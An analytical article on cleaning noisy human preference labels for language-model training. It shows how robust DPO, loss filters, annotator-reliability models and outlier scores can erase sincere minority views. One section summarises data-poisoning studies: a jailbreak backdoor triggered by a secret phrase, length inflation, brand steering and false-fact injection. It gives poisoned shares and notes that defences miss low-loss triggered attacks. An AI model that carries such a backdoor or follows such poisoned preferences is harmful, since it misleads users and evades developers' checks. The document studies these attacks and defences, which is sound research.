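| 20% | 32% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 30% | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| 40% | 44% | 37.5% | 33% |

If the share is negative, training can lower the total penalty indefinitely by widening the score gap in favour of A. Smoothing, by contrast, makes every minority look larger, including one that consists entirely of slips.

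Robust DPO does not harm minorities when ε, the flip rate it assumes, is correct. Suppose researchers take labels split 80/20 and flip a random fifth of them. The split becomes 68/32, and the correction returns (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 80%, restoring the minority's 20% share. The researchers can correct the split accurately because they chose ε themselves.

Developers have to choose a value for the flip rate ε, and the obvious sources all count disagreement as error. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of pairs in modern preference datasets are corrupted or inconsistent. Developers might also infer ε from how often annotators agree. If random flips alone explained why OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors agreed only 73% of the time, ε would be about 16%. Robust DPO with that setting would give no weight to any minority of up to 16%, and would shrink a 20% minority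 to about 6%.

Neither robust DPO nor label smoothing helped much in tests by Xu and colleagues. With 20% of labels flipped on UltraFeedback, robust DPO reached 61.7% accuracy and label smoothing 59.0%, compared with 58.6% for ordinary DPO. With 40% flipped, robust DPO fell to 47.7%. Both methods apply the same flip rate to every pair, but the flips in this experiment were concentrated on certain kinds of pairs.

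### Dropping labels that look wrong

Other methods look for individual suspect labels. Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorize exceptions, so many filters treat a label with high loss early in training as an error. Co-teaching, a well-known version, trains two networks at the same time, and each selects low-loss examples for the other to train on.

Suppose a reward model has correctly learned that 80% of people prefer a secular answer about grief to a religious one. Each label for the secular answer has a loss of 0.22 (−ln 0.8), and each label for the religious answer has a loss of 1.61 (−ln 0.2). A filter that drops the fifth of labels with the highest loss removes all the religious labels and nothing else. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn that filters of this type "can discard hard-but-correct feedback examples". Such filters can also miss attackers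 whose labels follow the common pattern.

Confident learning, the method behind the open-source library Cleanlab, computes its thresholds from the data. It trains a classifier and predicts each label with a copy trained without that label. The threshold for each class is the average predicted probability of that class over all items labelled with it. An item is suspect when its predicted probability for another class exceeds that class's threshold.

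Suppose every pair in a dataset splits people 80/20 like the grief pair, and the two answers appear in random order. The classes are "left is better" and "right is better", and the classifier correctly gives 80% to whichever side has the secular answer. The secular answer is on the left in 80% of the items labelled "left" and on the right in the other 20%, so the average predicted probability of "left" for these items is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. By symmetry, the average for "right" is the same. When a label favours the religious answer, the classifier gives the opposite side a probability of 0.8. This is above 0.68, so the rule flags every such label even though the classifier's probabilities are perfect.

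If the dataset also contains an equal number of easy pairs on which people split 99 to 1, the average rises to 0.83 and the religious labels pass. Whether the filter keeps a minority view can therefore depend on which unrelated prompts are in the dataset.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the samples in PKU-SafeRLHF (a dataset about harmful answers), 3.6% in NVIDIA's HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and 47.8% in the human preference dataset SHP. The paper calls these figures estimated noise ratios. But a classifier that guessed at random on balanced two-way labels would contradict about half of them, so a figure near 48% may mostly show that the classifier could not predict people's choices. That could happen because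 people were careless, because they differed, or because the classifier was weak.

Pan and colleagues cite the low figures as their reason for treating HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF as reliable ground truth. So they ran their flipping experiments on these three datasets, not on the two where Cleanlab found the most apparent disagreement.

R3M, which Bukharin and colleagues proposed in 2024, discounts suspect labels instead of dropping them. It assumes that corrupted labels are rare. Each label has its own correction δ, which training may add to the score gap to make the label easier to fit. Each unit of correction adds a penalty of λ to the loss. The labels that fit worst receive the largest corrections.

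In effect, λ limits how hard any one label can pull on the score gap. In ordinary training, a label's pull equals the probability the model gives to the opposite choice. On the grief pair, training settles at 80% for the secular answer, where 80 labels pulling 0.2 each balance 20 labels pulling 0.8 each. If λ is 0.5, the 20 religious labels can pull only 10 in total, and the balance moves to 87.5%. If λ is 0.1, it moves to 97.5%. A label can always contribute something under R3M, but a persistent minority has much less influence than its share of the labels warrants.

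### Flip rates that vary from pair to pair

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 drop the assumption of a uniform flip rate. This is more realistic, since annotators make more mistakes when comparing two long technical answers than two short ones, but it can also be worse for minorities. Suppose 80% of prompts are factual, with 5% of labels dissenting, and 20% involve values, with 30% dissenting. The overall rate of dissent is then 10%. Correcting every label with ε = 0.1 lowers the minority's estimated share on the value prompts from 30% to (0.3 − 0.1)/(1 − 2 × 0.1) = 25%. A method that estimates ε separately for each type of prompt, and treats all dissent as noise, sets ε to 0.3 on the value prompts and lowers that share to zero.

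FA-DPO estimates the flip rate ε for each pair from the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and how far apart their scores are. It trains the language model on the probability of the recorded label, (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where p is the model's probability that an annotator would make that choice without outside interference. Training alternates between updating the estimate of ε and updating the language model.

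When ε reaches 0.5, the pair stops affecting the language model, and above 0.5 the recorded label counts for the opposite answer. Xu and colleagues present this as self-correction, and it is the right response to a pair that someone has reversed on purpose. In their main experiments, a logistic formula on features of the pair generated the flips, and FA-DPO estimated them with another logistic formula that used only length. The estimate therefore had roughly the same form as the process that produced the flips, which helps explain why FA-DPO was no less accurate at 40% flips than at 20%. Human slips are unlikely to be so predictable, but sincere tastes might be, for example if a minority of annotators dislikes long answers and dissents mainly on pairs that differ in length.

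SelectiveRM, the method in the optimal-transport paper, compares labels on similar texts. It trains on single answers marked good or bad rather than on pairs. Optimal transport matches two collections, here the recorded labels and the reward model's predictions, so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch between a label and a prediction is larger when their texts are far apart in meaning and when the label differs from the prediction. SelectiveRM matches only a fixed share of the data, κ, and trains on what it matched. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus the share that Cleanlab flags.

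Labels that contradict their neighbours are hard to fit, so the method drops them first. If 100 people judged nearly identical religious answers, 80 marked them bad, 20 marked them good and κ was 0.8, the optimal solution would leave out the 20. The paper's stated premise is that clean labels should be more consistent with similar texts than noisy ones are, but a local minority's labels are by definition inconsistent with most labels on similar texts.

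CleanRM also works with single answers, and uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how often annotators mark a good answer as bad (μ) or a bad one as good (ν). A small network predicts both rates for each answer. The method uses these rates to estimate the true labels from the recorded ones, then adjusts the network until the estimated labels and their texts, taken together, resemble the trusted set. Finally, it trains the reward model with a corrected loss. When μ and ν both equal ε, this loss applies the robust DPO correction to single answers.

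The example that motivates the paper is very close to the grief pair. One response offers concrete, practical help, and the other offers empathy and reassurance. Pan and colleagues write that both are appropriate and that "neither criterion is universally dominant". Yet they then suppose, without giving a reason, that the true preference favours the practical response. They describe annotators who value emotional validation as a source of departures from it, and so class a sincere preference as noise.

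In practice, the answer to that question depends on who supplies the trusted labels, as with the trusted groups described earlier. The paper suggests getting them from experts, or by asking several people about the same item.

### Scoring the annotators

When several people label the same items and the developer knows who gave each label, a statistical model can estimate each annotator's reliability as well as the correct labels. The standard method, from Dawid and Skene (1979), uses expectation-maximization. It can start with the majority vote as a provisional answer for each item. It then estimates each annotator's reliability from how often they match those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

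Suppose three annotators with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 label a pair A, B and B, respectively. If A and B are equally likely to be right beforehand, the probability of these labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 when A is right and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 when B is right. The probability that A is right is then 0.144/0.180 = 0.8, so the most reliable annotator outweighs the other two.

Each vote has a weight of ln(η/(1 − η)), where η is the annotator's reliability. The weight is 2.20 for a reliability of 0.9, 0.41 for 0.6 and zero for 0.5. Below 0.5 it becomes negative, so the person's votes count for the opposite answer. If someone with a reliability of 0.2 votes for B, the odds of A quadruple. This helps when an annotator has confused the two buttons, but it turns a consistent dissenter's votes into evidence against her own view.

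Five careful annotators might judge many pairs like the one about grief, with four always preferring the secular answer and one always preferring the religious answer. The first majority vote would be secular on every pair, so the fifth annotator's estimated reliability would be zero after one round. The model would fit the labels equally well if every true answer were reversed and every reliability η became 1 − η. The majority therefore wins only because the procedure started from a majority vote, or because the developer assumed that most annotators are reliable.

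Real annotators also judge many ordinary pairs. Suppose the dissenter matches the accepted answer on 95% of ordinary pairs but never on value-laden ones, which make up 30% of her work. Her reliability is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, while a colleague who matches 95% of the time on everything has 0.95. Her vote then has about a quarter of the weight of her colleague's, even on the ordinary pairs, which she judges just as well.

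Some models instead score attentiveness, a, which is the probability that an annotator reads the item rather than answering at random. (MACE, a tool for finding spammers, works on a similar principle, and CrowdTruth scores workers by their agreement with others.) With two options, an annotator's reliability is a + (1 − a)/2. This can't fall below 0.5, so no vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer. But a match rate of 0.665 implies an attentiveness of 33%, so a developer who removes users below 50% would remove the dissenter as inattentive, even though she read the questions carefully.

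RE-PO adapts this approach to data with only one label per pair, where there are no other annotators to compare with. The language model in training takes their place. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability p, and the annotator's reliability is η, RE-PO estimates the chance that the label is correct as

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

The recorded choice then gets a weight of w in training and the opposite choice gets 1 − w. Each annotator's reliability moves gradually towards the average w of their labels. Cao and colleagues start every annotator's reliability at 0.9 in their main experiments.

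RE-PO catches plain mistakes. In one example from the paper, the prompt asked only for a number from 1 to 14 to classify a text. The response labeled as preferred gave the right number, then added a long series of invented exercises, some of them wrong. The rejected response gave the number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was correct, and few people would defend the label as a minority view.

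Cao and colleagues also prove that repeated updates recover an annotator's true reliability, given unlimited data and a model that already matches the true distribution of preferences. Reliability here means agreement with a single underlying preference. Suppose the model correctly estimates that 20% of people prefer the religious answer in a pair, and an annotator who judges only such pairs always chooses it. Her estimated reliability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.69, 0.36, 0.12 and 0.03 over four updates. RE-PO drives it towards zero even though the model has the size of her group right, because the formula doesn't allow for a person who consistently holds the minority preference.

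Her reliability score recovers if she also judges easier pairs. If the model gives her choices on those pairs 95% probability, her score settles at 0.64 when half of her pairs are contested and at 0.92 when 30% are. These figures assume the model's predictions stay fixed, but in real training the model learns from labels RE-PO has already discounted. If its probability for the religious answers falls from 20% to 2%, the 0.92 drops to 0.70, so her labels get even less weight in the next round.

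On MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators, RE-PO gave most of them high reliability scores and a smaller group clearly lower ones. The low group appeared with both base models and every starting value tested. Cao and colleagues call these annotators noisy, but report no check on whether they were careless, had different tastes or had read the instructions differently.

### How large the gains are

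The table gives results for the four recent methods. Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model favours the originally preferred answer. R² is the share of the variation in test labels that the model's predictions explain, and it is negative if the model does worse than always predicting the average. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which an automatic judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length.

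| Method | Training data | Labels flipped | Measure | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FA-DPO | UltraFeedback | 20% | Accuracy | 58.6% | 69.8% |
| FA-DPO | UltraFeedback | 40% | Accuracy | 51.9% | 70.8% |
| FA-DPO | HH_Golden | 40% | Accuracy | 58.6% | 98.8% |
| SelectiveRM | HelpSteer | 20% | R² | 0.087 | 0.308 |
| SelectiveRM | UltraFeedback | 20% | R² | 0.395 | 0.461 |
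| SelectiveRM | PKU-SafeRLHF | 20% | R² | 0.642 | 0.772 |
| CleanRM | HelpSteer | Rate varies by item | R² | −0.187 | 0.343 |
| CleanRM | UltraFeedback | Rate varies by item | R² | 0.383 | 0.483 |
| CleanRM | PKU-SafeRLHF | Rate varies by item | R² | 0.652 | 0.803 |
| RE-PO | UltraFeedback prompts | None | Win rate | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| RE-PO | MultiPref | None | Win rate | 36.7% | 41.1% |

The FA-DPO rows are for Pythia-1B. The first RE-PO row is for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the second is for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both trained with DPO.

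The gains over ordinary training are mostly large, but those over rival cleaning methods are smaller. On UltraFeedback, SelectiveRM reached an R² of 0.461, compared with 0.456 for the best alternative, and CleanRM reached 0.483, compared with 0.470 for a method that used the same trusted labels. Letting the assumed flip rate vary by item seems to help when the actual rate does. CleanRM's R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100 when Pan and colleagues gave it a single rate for all items.

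HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data, is an unusually easy test. Ordinary DPO scores 98.9% on it without flipped labels, so there is hardly any disagreement left in it to preserve. On UltraFeedback, the accuracy figures overstate how much flipped labels affect what the models write. Ordinary DPO's win rate against its starting model fell only from 67.0% without flips to 64.4% with 40% of labels flipped, although its accuracy fell almost to chance.

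RE-PO's main comparisons don't test how it handles randomly flipped labels, because they involve no added flips. The UltraFeedback-based data doesn't identify annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one virtual annotator. The seven-point gain also depends on the starting reliability, which was 0.9. At 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, the gain was two to three points, with win rates between 30.9% and 31.4%. They tested flipped labels separately, with a small model and simulated annotators, and RE-PO's estimates closely followed the reliabilities they had set.

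Better reward models also improved behaviour after reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B with rewards from CleanRM and tested it on prompts designed to extract toxic content. An automatic judge rated 51.5% of its responses safe, compared with 28.7% after training with an ordinary reward model. Most people would accept a single standard for such prompts, so the result is weak evidence about prompts where values differ.

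### Why the tests miss harm to minorities

These experiments can show whether a method recovers from errors of a known kind and amount. That is useful to a developer who has independent evidence of such errors, for instance from a broken interface that recorded clicks on the wrong side. The experiments can't show whether the method preserves sincere dissent, because they count every original label as true and every reversed label as false. The added errors also don't form a consistent pattern in one person's labels across prompts, as a religious annotator's choices would, so the tests don't measure whether a method can tell errors from convictions.

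Suppose a dataset contained 1,000 labels on pairs like the one about grief, 800 for the secular answer and 200 for the religious one. Researchers reverse 20% at random, which leaves 680 and 320. A filter then removes all 320 religious labels, half of which are sincere and half reversed. The resulting reward model ranks the secular answer higher every time and scores 80% on the original labels, the highest possible accuracy. A model that had learned the true 80/20 split would also score 80%, because accuracy only measures which answer a model ranks higher.

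Mean squared error and mean absolute error would both show the difference, but absolute error favours the wrong model. If the secular answer wins 80% of the time, predicting 80% gives a mean squared error of 0.16 and predicting 100% gives 0.20, so squared error favours the model that kept the minority view. The mean absolute errors are 0.32 and 0.20, so absolute error favours the model that erased it. Pan and colleagues report that SelectiveRM cut squared error on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.089 to 0.057 and absolute error from 0.273 to 0.074. Absolute error fell more partly because it favours confident predictions, which are appropriate only where the test labels have one right answer.

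Even squared error needs test data that still includes minority views. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, and when a dataset has only one label per pair, we can't tell which labels most people would reject. A fairer test would start with data from several identified annotators per pair, flip some of the labels, and count how many unflipped labels the method discards or reverses in each subgroup. MultiPref has the necessary labels, but Cao and colleagues used it to compare win rates.

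## Experiments with deliberately poisoned labels

Random errors partly cancel out. If 100 annotators toss coins to choose between a short answer and a long one, one answer typically ends up about 10 labels ahead (√100). If 100 attackers all choose the long answer, that answer ends up 100 labels ahead. A few coordinated labels can therefore bias a model more than many random errors. If the attackers target one topic, the model's accuracy on other topics may not change. Labels from sincere minorities also favor the same kind of answer and often concern only a few topics.

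### Attacks by annotators and through public data

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a malicious annotator in Anthropic's harmlessness data. The annotator wanted a model that refuses harmful requests as usual but complies when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Poisoning 0.5% of the data (212 conversations) was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the phrase was present, the reward model ranked the safer answer higher only 44% of the time, down from 75%. Without the phrase, its accuracy stayed about the same even when 10% of the data was poisoned, so a developer who tested it on ordinary prompts would have seen nothing wrong.

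Passing the hidden behaviour on to the chat model was harder and required poisoning about 5% of the labels, or less if training ran longer or the attack covered a single harmful topic. Rando and Tramèr attribute this to the two stages of training, because the attacker labels answers for the reward model but can't choose what the language model writes during reinforcement learning. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), they thought the amount required might be impractical. *SAFER* (2025) cites a study that planted hidden behaviour by poisoning 0.5% of the data under DPO, which skips the reward model.

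Attackers may also have ordinary goals, such as making a model write longer answers, which cost more when companies charge by length. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this by reversing 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. They assumed the attacker had access to the whole dataset, which a single annotator would rarely have. Average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens (word fragments), and the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%.

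Wang and colleagues tested a defence that removed the 5% of examples with the highest training loss, then trained again. Average length fell to 77 tokens, but about 60% of the added length remained. Harmful answers increased further, to 12.0%. The filter may have discarded correct safety labels that were hard to learn, although the paper doesn't analyse what it removed. The reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer returned to its unpoisoned level of 69.9%, so a developer who checked only that number would have concluded that the filter worked. This is a single comparison on one small model, and the size of the increase in harmful answers is uncertain.

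In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added new pairs to two public datasets, equal to between 1% and 5% of the original data, to make a model mention a chosen company or group, such as Pfizer or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the reward models' accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 71.8%. Across both datasets, however, the poisoned reward models preferred the promoted kind of answer to the one people had originally chosen in 80% to 95% of comparisons. After three rounds of training the language model on its own highest-scoring answers, the attack had worked in 18 of 24 cases.

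Baumgärtner and colleagues call detection ineffective because the poisoned answers closely resembled clean ones in wording and meaning, which is weaker evidence than a test of actual detectors. Separating the data sources was more promising. When a reward model trained on clean data chose among the poisoned language model's answers, it picked few of the answers the attack promoted until they made up most of the options. However, the researchers only re-ranked existing answers and didn't train a new language model on the clean reward model's choices.

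Removing only some of the poisoned labels may help less than expected. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarizes results from PoisonBench, a benchmark for data poisoning attacks, in which the effect grew log-linearly with the poisoned share of the data. With log-linear growth, each halving of the poisoned share reduces the effect by the same amount, so a filter that removes half of the bad labels can leave most of the damage.

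### Attacks through ordinary user feedback

More recently, in *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who was an ordinary user rather than an annotator, and who could only write prompts and rate answers up or down. They used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from ratings of single answers, to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 ratings. A tenth of the ratings came from the attacker. On multiple-choice questions about an animal that doesn't exist, the model chose the attacker's false claim 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

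The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate of false choices from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned ratings all reinforce one point, while ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and so doesn't counteract them.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. The model did produce insecure code in 60% of responses to coding prompts. But it repeated invented facts only after the researchers poisoned half of a set of 10,000 examples, and then in 16% of answers. Under DPO, the reported effect was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The paper calls this comparable to KTO, but both figures are far below 51%. The researchers did not test a defence.

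If the number of poisoned labels matters more than their share of the data, collecting more honest feedback won't do much to dilute an attack, and a very small group of sincere users can also influence the model. Suppose an assistant misdescribes the funeral rites of a small religion, and 100 members of that religion rate the wrong answers down. Their ratings are few, one-sided, limited to a subject nobody else rates, and contrary to the model's usual answer. A filter built to stop the false financial news would likely flag them.

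### Defences that come with proofs

The early studies tried simple remedies. Newer ones try to prove a limit on the damage, usually without identifying the poisoned labels.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use a method called Trim-K to remove the K pairs on which a reversed label would do the most harm. They can calculate this harm before training. A label's pull is the probability the model gives to the opposite choice, so reversing a secular label on the grief pair removes a pull of 0.2 and adds one of 0.8 the other way, a total change of 1. The total is 1 whatever the model predicts, so the harm varies only with how far apart the two answers are in the text features the model uses. Trim-K therefore drops the K pairs whose answers are furthest apart.

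The researchers tested trimming on 160,000 pairs from SHP with 30% of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test and not an estimate of real attacks. They measured the distance between the resulting model's probabilities and those of a model trained on all the clean data, with 0 meaning identical probabilities. When the attacker flipped the labels of the most influential pairs, trimming cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. A second attack steered the model towards a specific target. Against this attack, a penalty for drifting from the starting model gave a distance of 0.130, and adding trimming reduced it only to 0.118.

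The guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flipped labels, which a developer doesn't know, and setting K too high wastes good data. Yang and colleagues found that their methods with the drift penalty helped when 20% to 30% of labels were flipped, but that with fewer flips the loss of clean information could outweigh the harm from the attack. Most of the successful attacks described above used 10% of the data or less. The proofs cover only models that adjust a weighted sum of fixed text features, though the paper includes preliminary tests on small nonlinear models.

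Trim-K ignores which answer people preferred, so it doesn't favor the majority. If 100 people judged the grief pair, their labels would all have the same impact score, and Trim-K would generally either keep the whole 80/20 split or remove all of it. It would probably remove the labels if secular and religious answers lie far apart in the features. Trimming could then remove the prompts on which values differ most visibly, leaving the model to answer them as it did before.

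*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who watches the model change during training and adapts. At each training step, the attacker supplies the next data point with a fixed probability. The paper calculates a certificate, which is an upper bound on the average damage any such attacker can do in the long run, and uses it to choose safer training settings, including the strength of regularization, which pulls the model's parameters towards zero. In tests on image data, every attack tried did less damage than the certificate allowed. The preference experiment used HelpSteer scores and a reward model that was only a weighted sum of fixed features. The paper leaves deep networks to future work.

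Regularization reduces the influence of labels most on rare topics, regardless of the annotators' opinions. In a simplified model with a separate parameter for each topic and a squared-error loss, training keeps a fraction f/(f + σ) of the labels' effect on a topic, where f is the topic's share of the data and σ is the regularization strength. With σ at 0.01, labels keep 98% of their effect on a topic that fills half the dataset and 50% on one that fills 1%. Attackers who concentrate on a topic that rare lose half their influence, but so do the members of the small religion.

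Theory also suggests that attackers must add many preference pairs to cause large changes. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) prove bounds on how many pairs an attacker needs to impose a chosen behaviour. Their results suggest that when that behaviour is far from the starting model's, DPO stays closer to its starting point than training with a reward model does. This gives some protection against attackers, but it would also limit the influence of a sincere group whose preferences are far from the starting model's.

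### What these filters do to small sincere groups

Nobody sincerely wants harmful answers that appear only after a secret phrase, so a filter aimed at that pattern should suppress few sincere views. But the other attacks promoted things that some honest annotators also prefer.

| What the attackers promoted | Poisoned share in the main tests | Who might sincerely give similar labels |
|---|---|---|
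| Harmful answers after a secret phrase | 0.5% to 10% | Almost nobody |
| Longer answers | 5% | People who like detail |
| Praise or criticism of a company or group | 1% to 5% | Its supporters or critics |
| A false factual claim | 10% | People who believe it |

A developer might group labels by pattern and remove every consistent group that makes up less than 1% of the data. This removes an attack with 0.5% of the labels, but also every sincere view of that size, and an attack with 5% still gets through. Raising the cutoff to 10% stops the larger attack but also removes sincere views held by 5% of annotators. If the developer instead protects all small consistent groups, attackers can get through by labeling consistently or copying a real minority. The right cutoff depends on how many small groups are hostile, and these studies include no estimate of that.

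High-loss filtering can remove sincere dissenters' labels before it removes an attacker's. Sincere dissenters usually judge the same kinds of prompts as the majority, so their labels keep a high loss throughout training, such as the 1.61 for each religious label on the grief pair. Attackers who rely on a secret phrase are the only ones labeling prompts that contain it, so the model can learn their pattern without other labels contradicting it. With 5% of the data poisoned, Rando and Tramèr's reward model scored the attacker's choice higher on about 70% of the test pairs containing the phrase. If it also gave the attacker's choices a probability of 70%, each poisoned label would have a loss of only 0.36 (−ln 0.7). A filter that removes the highest-loss labels first would then remove every religious label before any poisoned one.

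None of these experiments measured how a poisoning defence affected sincere minority labels. *TPO* (2026) came close. Its training method has separate protections against shifts in prompts, groups and preferences, and on one benchmark it reports accuracy for the worst-off group as well as the average. The researchers also tested poisoning on that benchmark by reversing 10% to 40% of the training labels, but for this test they switched off the group protection and reported only average accuracy. If a defence raises accuracy from 80% to 82% for 95% of annotators and cuts it from 80% to 50% for the rest, the average still rises to 80.4%.

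The wording of some papers makes the omission easier to overlook. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists "systematic differences across annotators" among the causes of noise in unpoisoned data. Researchers who treat these differences as a source of noise have no reason to count their loss as a harm.

### Defences that don't judge content

A developer can also restrict who contributes and how much, regardless of their opinions. The studies above mostly altered or added records without assigning them to individual people, so they provide little direct evidence on such restrictions, but their numbers do show what the restrictions would have to achieve.

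Limiting each person's share of the labels raises the number of people needed for an attack. The 20 or so workers who supplied most of Anthropic's early data gave about 4% of it each, on average, so one of them could have come close to the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed to corrupt a chat model. With 100,000 labels and a limit of 100 per person, the same attack would take 50 people. Corrupting only the reward model, which required 0.5% of the labels, would take five. An attack that needs only 100 ratings, like the one using false financial news, would still take one person.

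Lowering the limit on each annotator's share of the labels requires more annotators. In a team of 40 contractors, about the size of OpenAI's for InstructGPT, each has to supply 2.5% of the labels on average, which is five times the 0.5% that corrupted a reward model. A limit across the whole dataset also misses attackers who use all their labels on one subject. A limit per subject would catch them, but it could suppress the views of a minority with few annotators. If only five annotators know a particular religion, a limit of ten labels per subject means they can supply at most 50 labels about it. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving a minority's labels extra weight for text that affects it, but this weakens the limit. If each of the group's labels counts five times, an attacker who joins the group also gets five times the influence.

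Provenance checks establish which account, project, or version of a public dataset a label came from. They suit the attack in *Best-of-Venom*, where someone adds pairs to data that others download. A developer who compares the download with a signed original would spot the additions without reading them. The checks don't help against a hired annotator who submits poisoned labels through the proper channel. They also exclude honest people who can't or won't prove their identity, which may most affect groups with reason to fear exposure.

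An attacker has to corrupt both the language model's examples and the reward model's labels if they come from separate sources. But this separation can also suppress a minority view that is present in only one source. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' simulation, the clean reward model didn't select the promoted answers because nothing in its training data favoured them. For the same reason, it wouldn't select religious answers to grieving users if no devout annotators had labelled its data. Developers who use this defence need to recruit people with minority views for both sources.

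In Anthropic's data, the person who wrote a prompt also judged the answers. Rando and Tramèr point out that a second annotator could do the judging, so that no one person would control both the prompt and the judgment. But if one annotator in five is devout and judges are assigned at random, a devout person's question about grief goes to a secular judge four times out of five. Drawing the judge at random from several people who share the writer's background would avoid this, as long as attackers aren't a majority of that group.

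Trusted test items, for which the developer already knows the correct label, are good at exposing annotators who don't read the responses they are judging. But poisoners can label these items honestly and give false labels only on the subject they are targeting. Test items on that subject would catch them, but the developer would have to guess the target first. On questions of value, such items would also wrongly flag annotators who sincerely disagree with the developer's label.

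Some training no longer uses outside preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that a method called GRPO can score answers with fixed rules, for instance by checking a result, which leaves attackers no labels to poison. This is a strong defence for mathematics and code. But no rule can check whether a grieving person should hear about faith, so developers still have to ask people about such questions and decide whom to believe.

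## Tests of outlier detection on crowds with known spammers

In the experiments so far, researchers invented the bad labels and so chose how bad annotators behave. Real spammers may behave differently. Testing a filter on them requires a dataset in which someone identified the spammers by other means and kept their answers. Such datasets are rare because teams usually delete spam before they publish. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets, found two suitable, and used them to test three common ways of scoring annotators.

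### Three scores for an annotator

All three scores come from the labels alone. A developer calculates a score for each annotator and removes the people with the lowest ones.

The simplest score is an annotator's average agreement with everyone else, measured with Cohen's kappa. For two annotators,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own mix of answers. Suppose one annotator marks 70 of 100 chatbot conversations as safe, another marks 60 as safe, and they agree on 80. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54) = 0.57.

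Kappa is harder to interpret when nearly all items have the same correct answer. If two annotators each mark 95 of 100 conversations as safe and agree on 92, chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa is only 0.16. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy et al., 2013) compared several scores with annotators' actual accuracy on three language tasks with known answers. On a task that almost everyone got right, the correlation with accuracy was 0.13 for average kappa and 0.81 for plain agreement.

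CrowdTruth is meant to avoid penalizing workers for unclear items. In *CrowdTruth 2.0*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) calculate a worker's quality score by multiplying two averages. The first is the worker's average agreement with each other worker. The second is the average cosine similarity between the worker's answer to an item and everyone else's combined answers to it. Both averages give less weight to items that split the crowd, and the first also gives less weight to low-scoring workers. Because item and worker scores depend on each other, the software starts them all at 1 and recalculates until they stabilize.

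On the grief pair, 80 people chose the secular answer and 20 the religious one, so the cosine is 80/√(80² + 20²) = 0.97 for a secular vote and 20/√(80² + 20²) = 0.24 for a religious one. A worker whose pairs all split this way would score 0.8 × 0.97 = 0.78 after one round by always voting with the majority, and 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.05 by always voting with the minority.

MACE, the model that Hovy and colleagues introduced, is a relative of the Dawid-Skene method. It assumes that every item has one true answer. For each label, the annotator either copies that answer, with probability θ (their competence), or draws a label from a personal spamming habit, ξ, which is the same for every item:

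P(answer k) = θ × (1 if k is the true answer, otherwise 0) + (1 − θ) × ξₖ

Suppose an annotator has a competence of 0.6 and a habit of choosing "safe" 90% of the time. She marks a truly unsafe conversation as unsafe with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. Since a developer sees only the labels, MACE estimates the true answers, competences and habits that together best explain them. Its most accurate version also assumes that nearly everyone either tries or doesn't care. On the three tasks with known answers, its competence scores correlated with annotators' accuracy at 0.90 or higher. MACE gives low scorers' answers less weight without discarding anyone, but Hovy and colleagues also suggest using the scores to choose whom to invite back and whom to block, and other researchers have used them as a cutoff.

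The next table shows the three scores for a large crowd that labels many pairs like the one about grief. 80% of the crowd always prefers the secular answer, which is on the left in half of the pairs.

| Annotator | Average kappa | CrowdTruth, first round | MACE competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the secular answer | 0.6 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Always prefers the religious answer | −0.6 | 0.05 | 0 |
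| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Always clicks left | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

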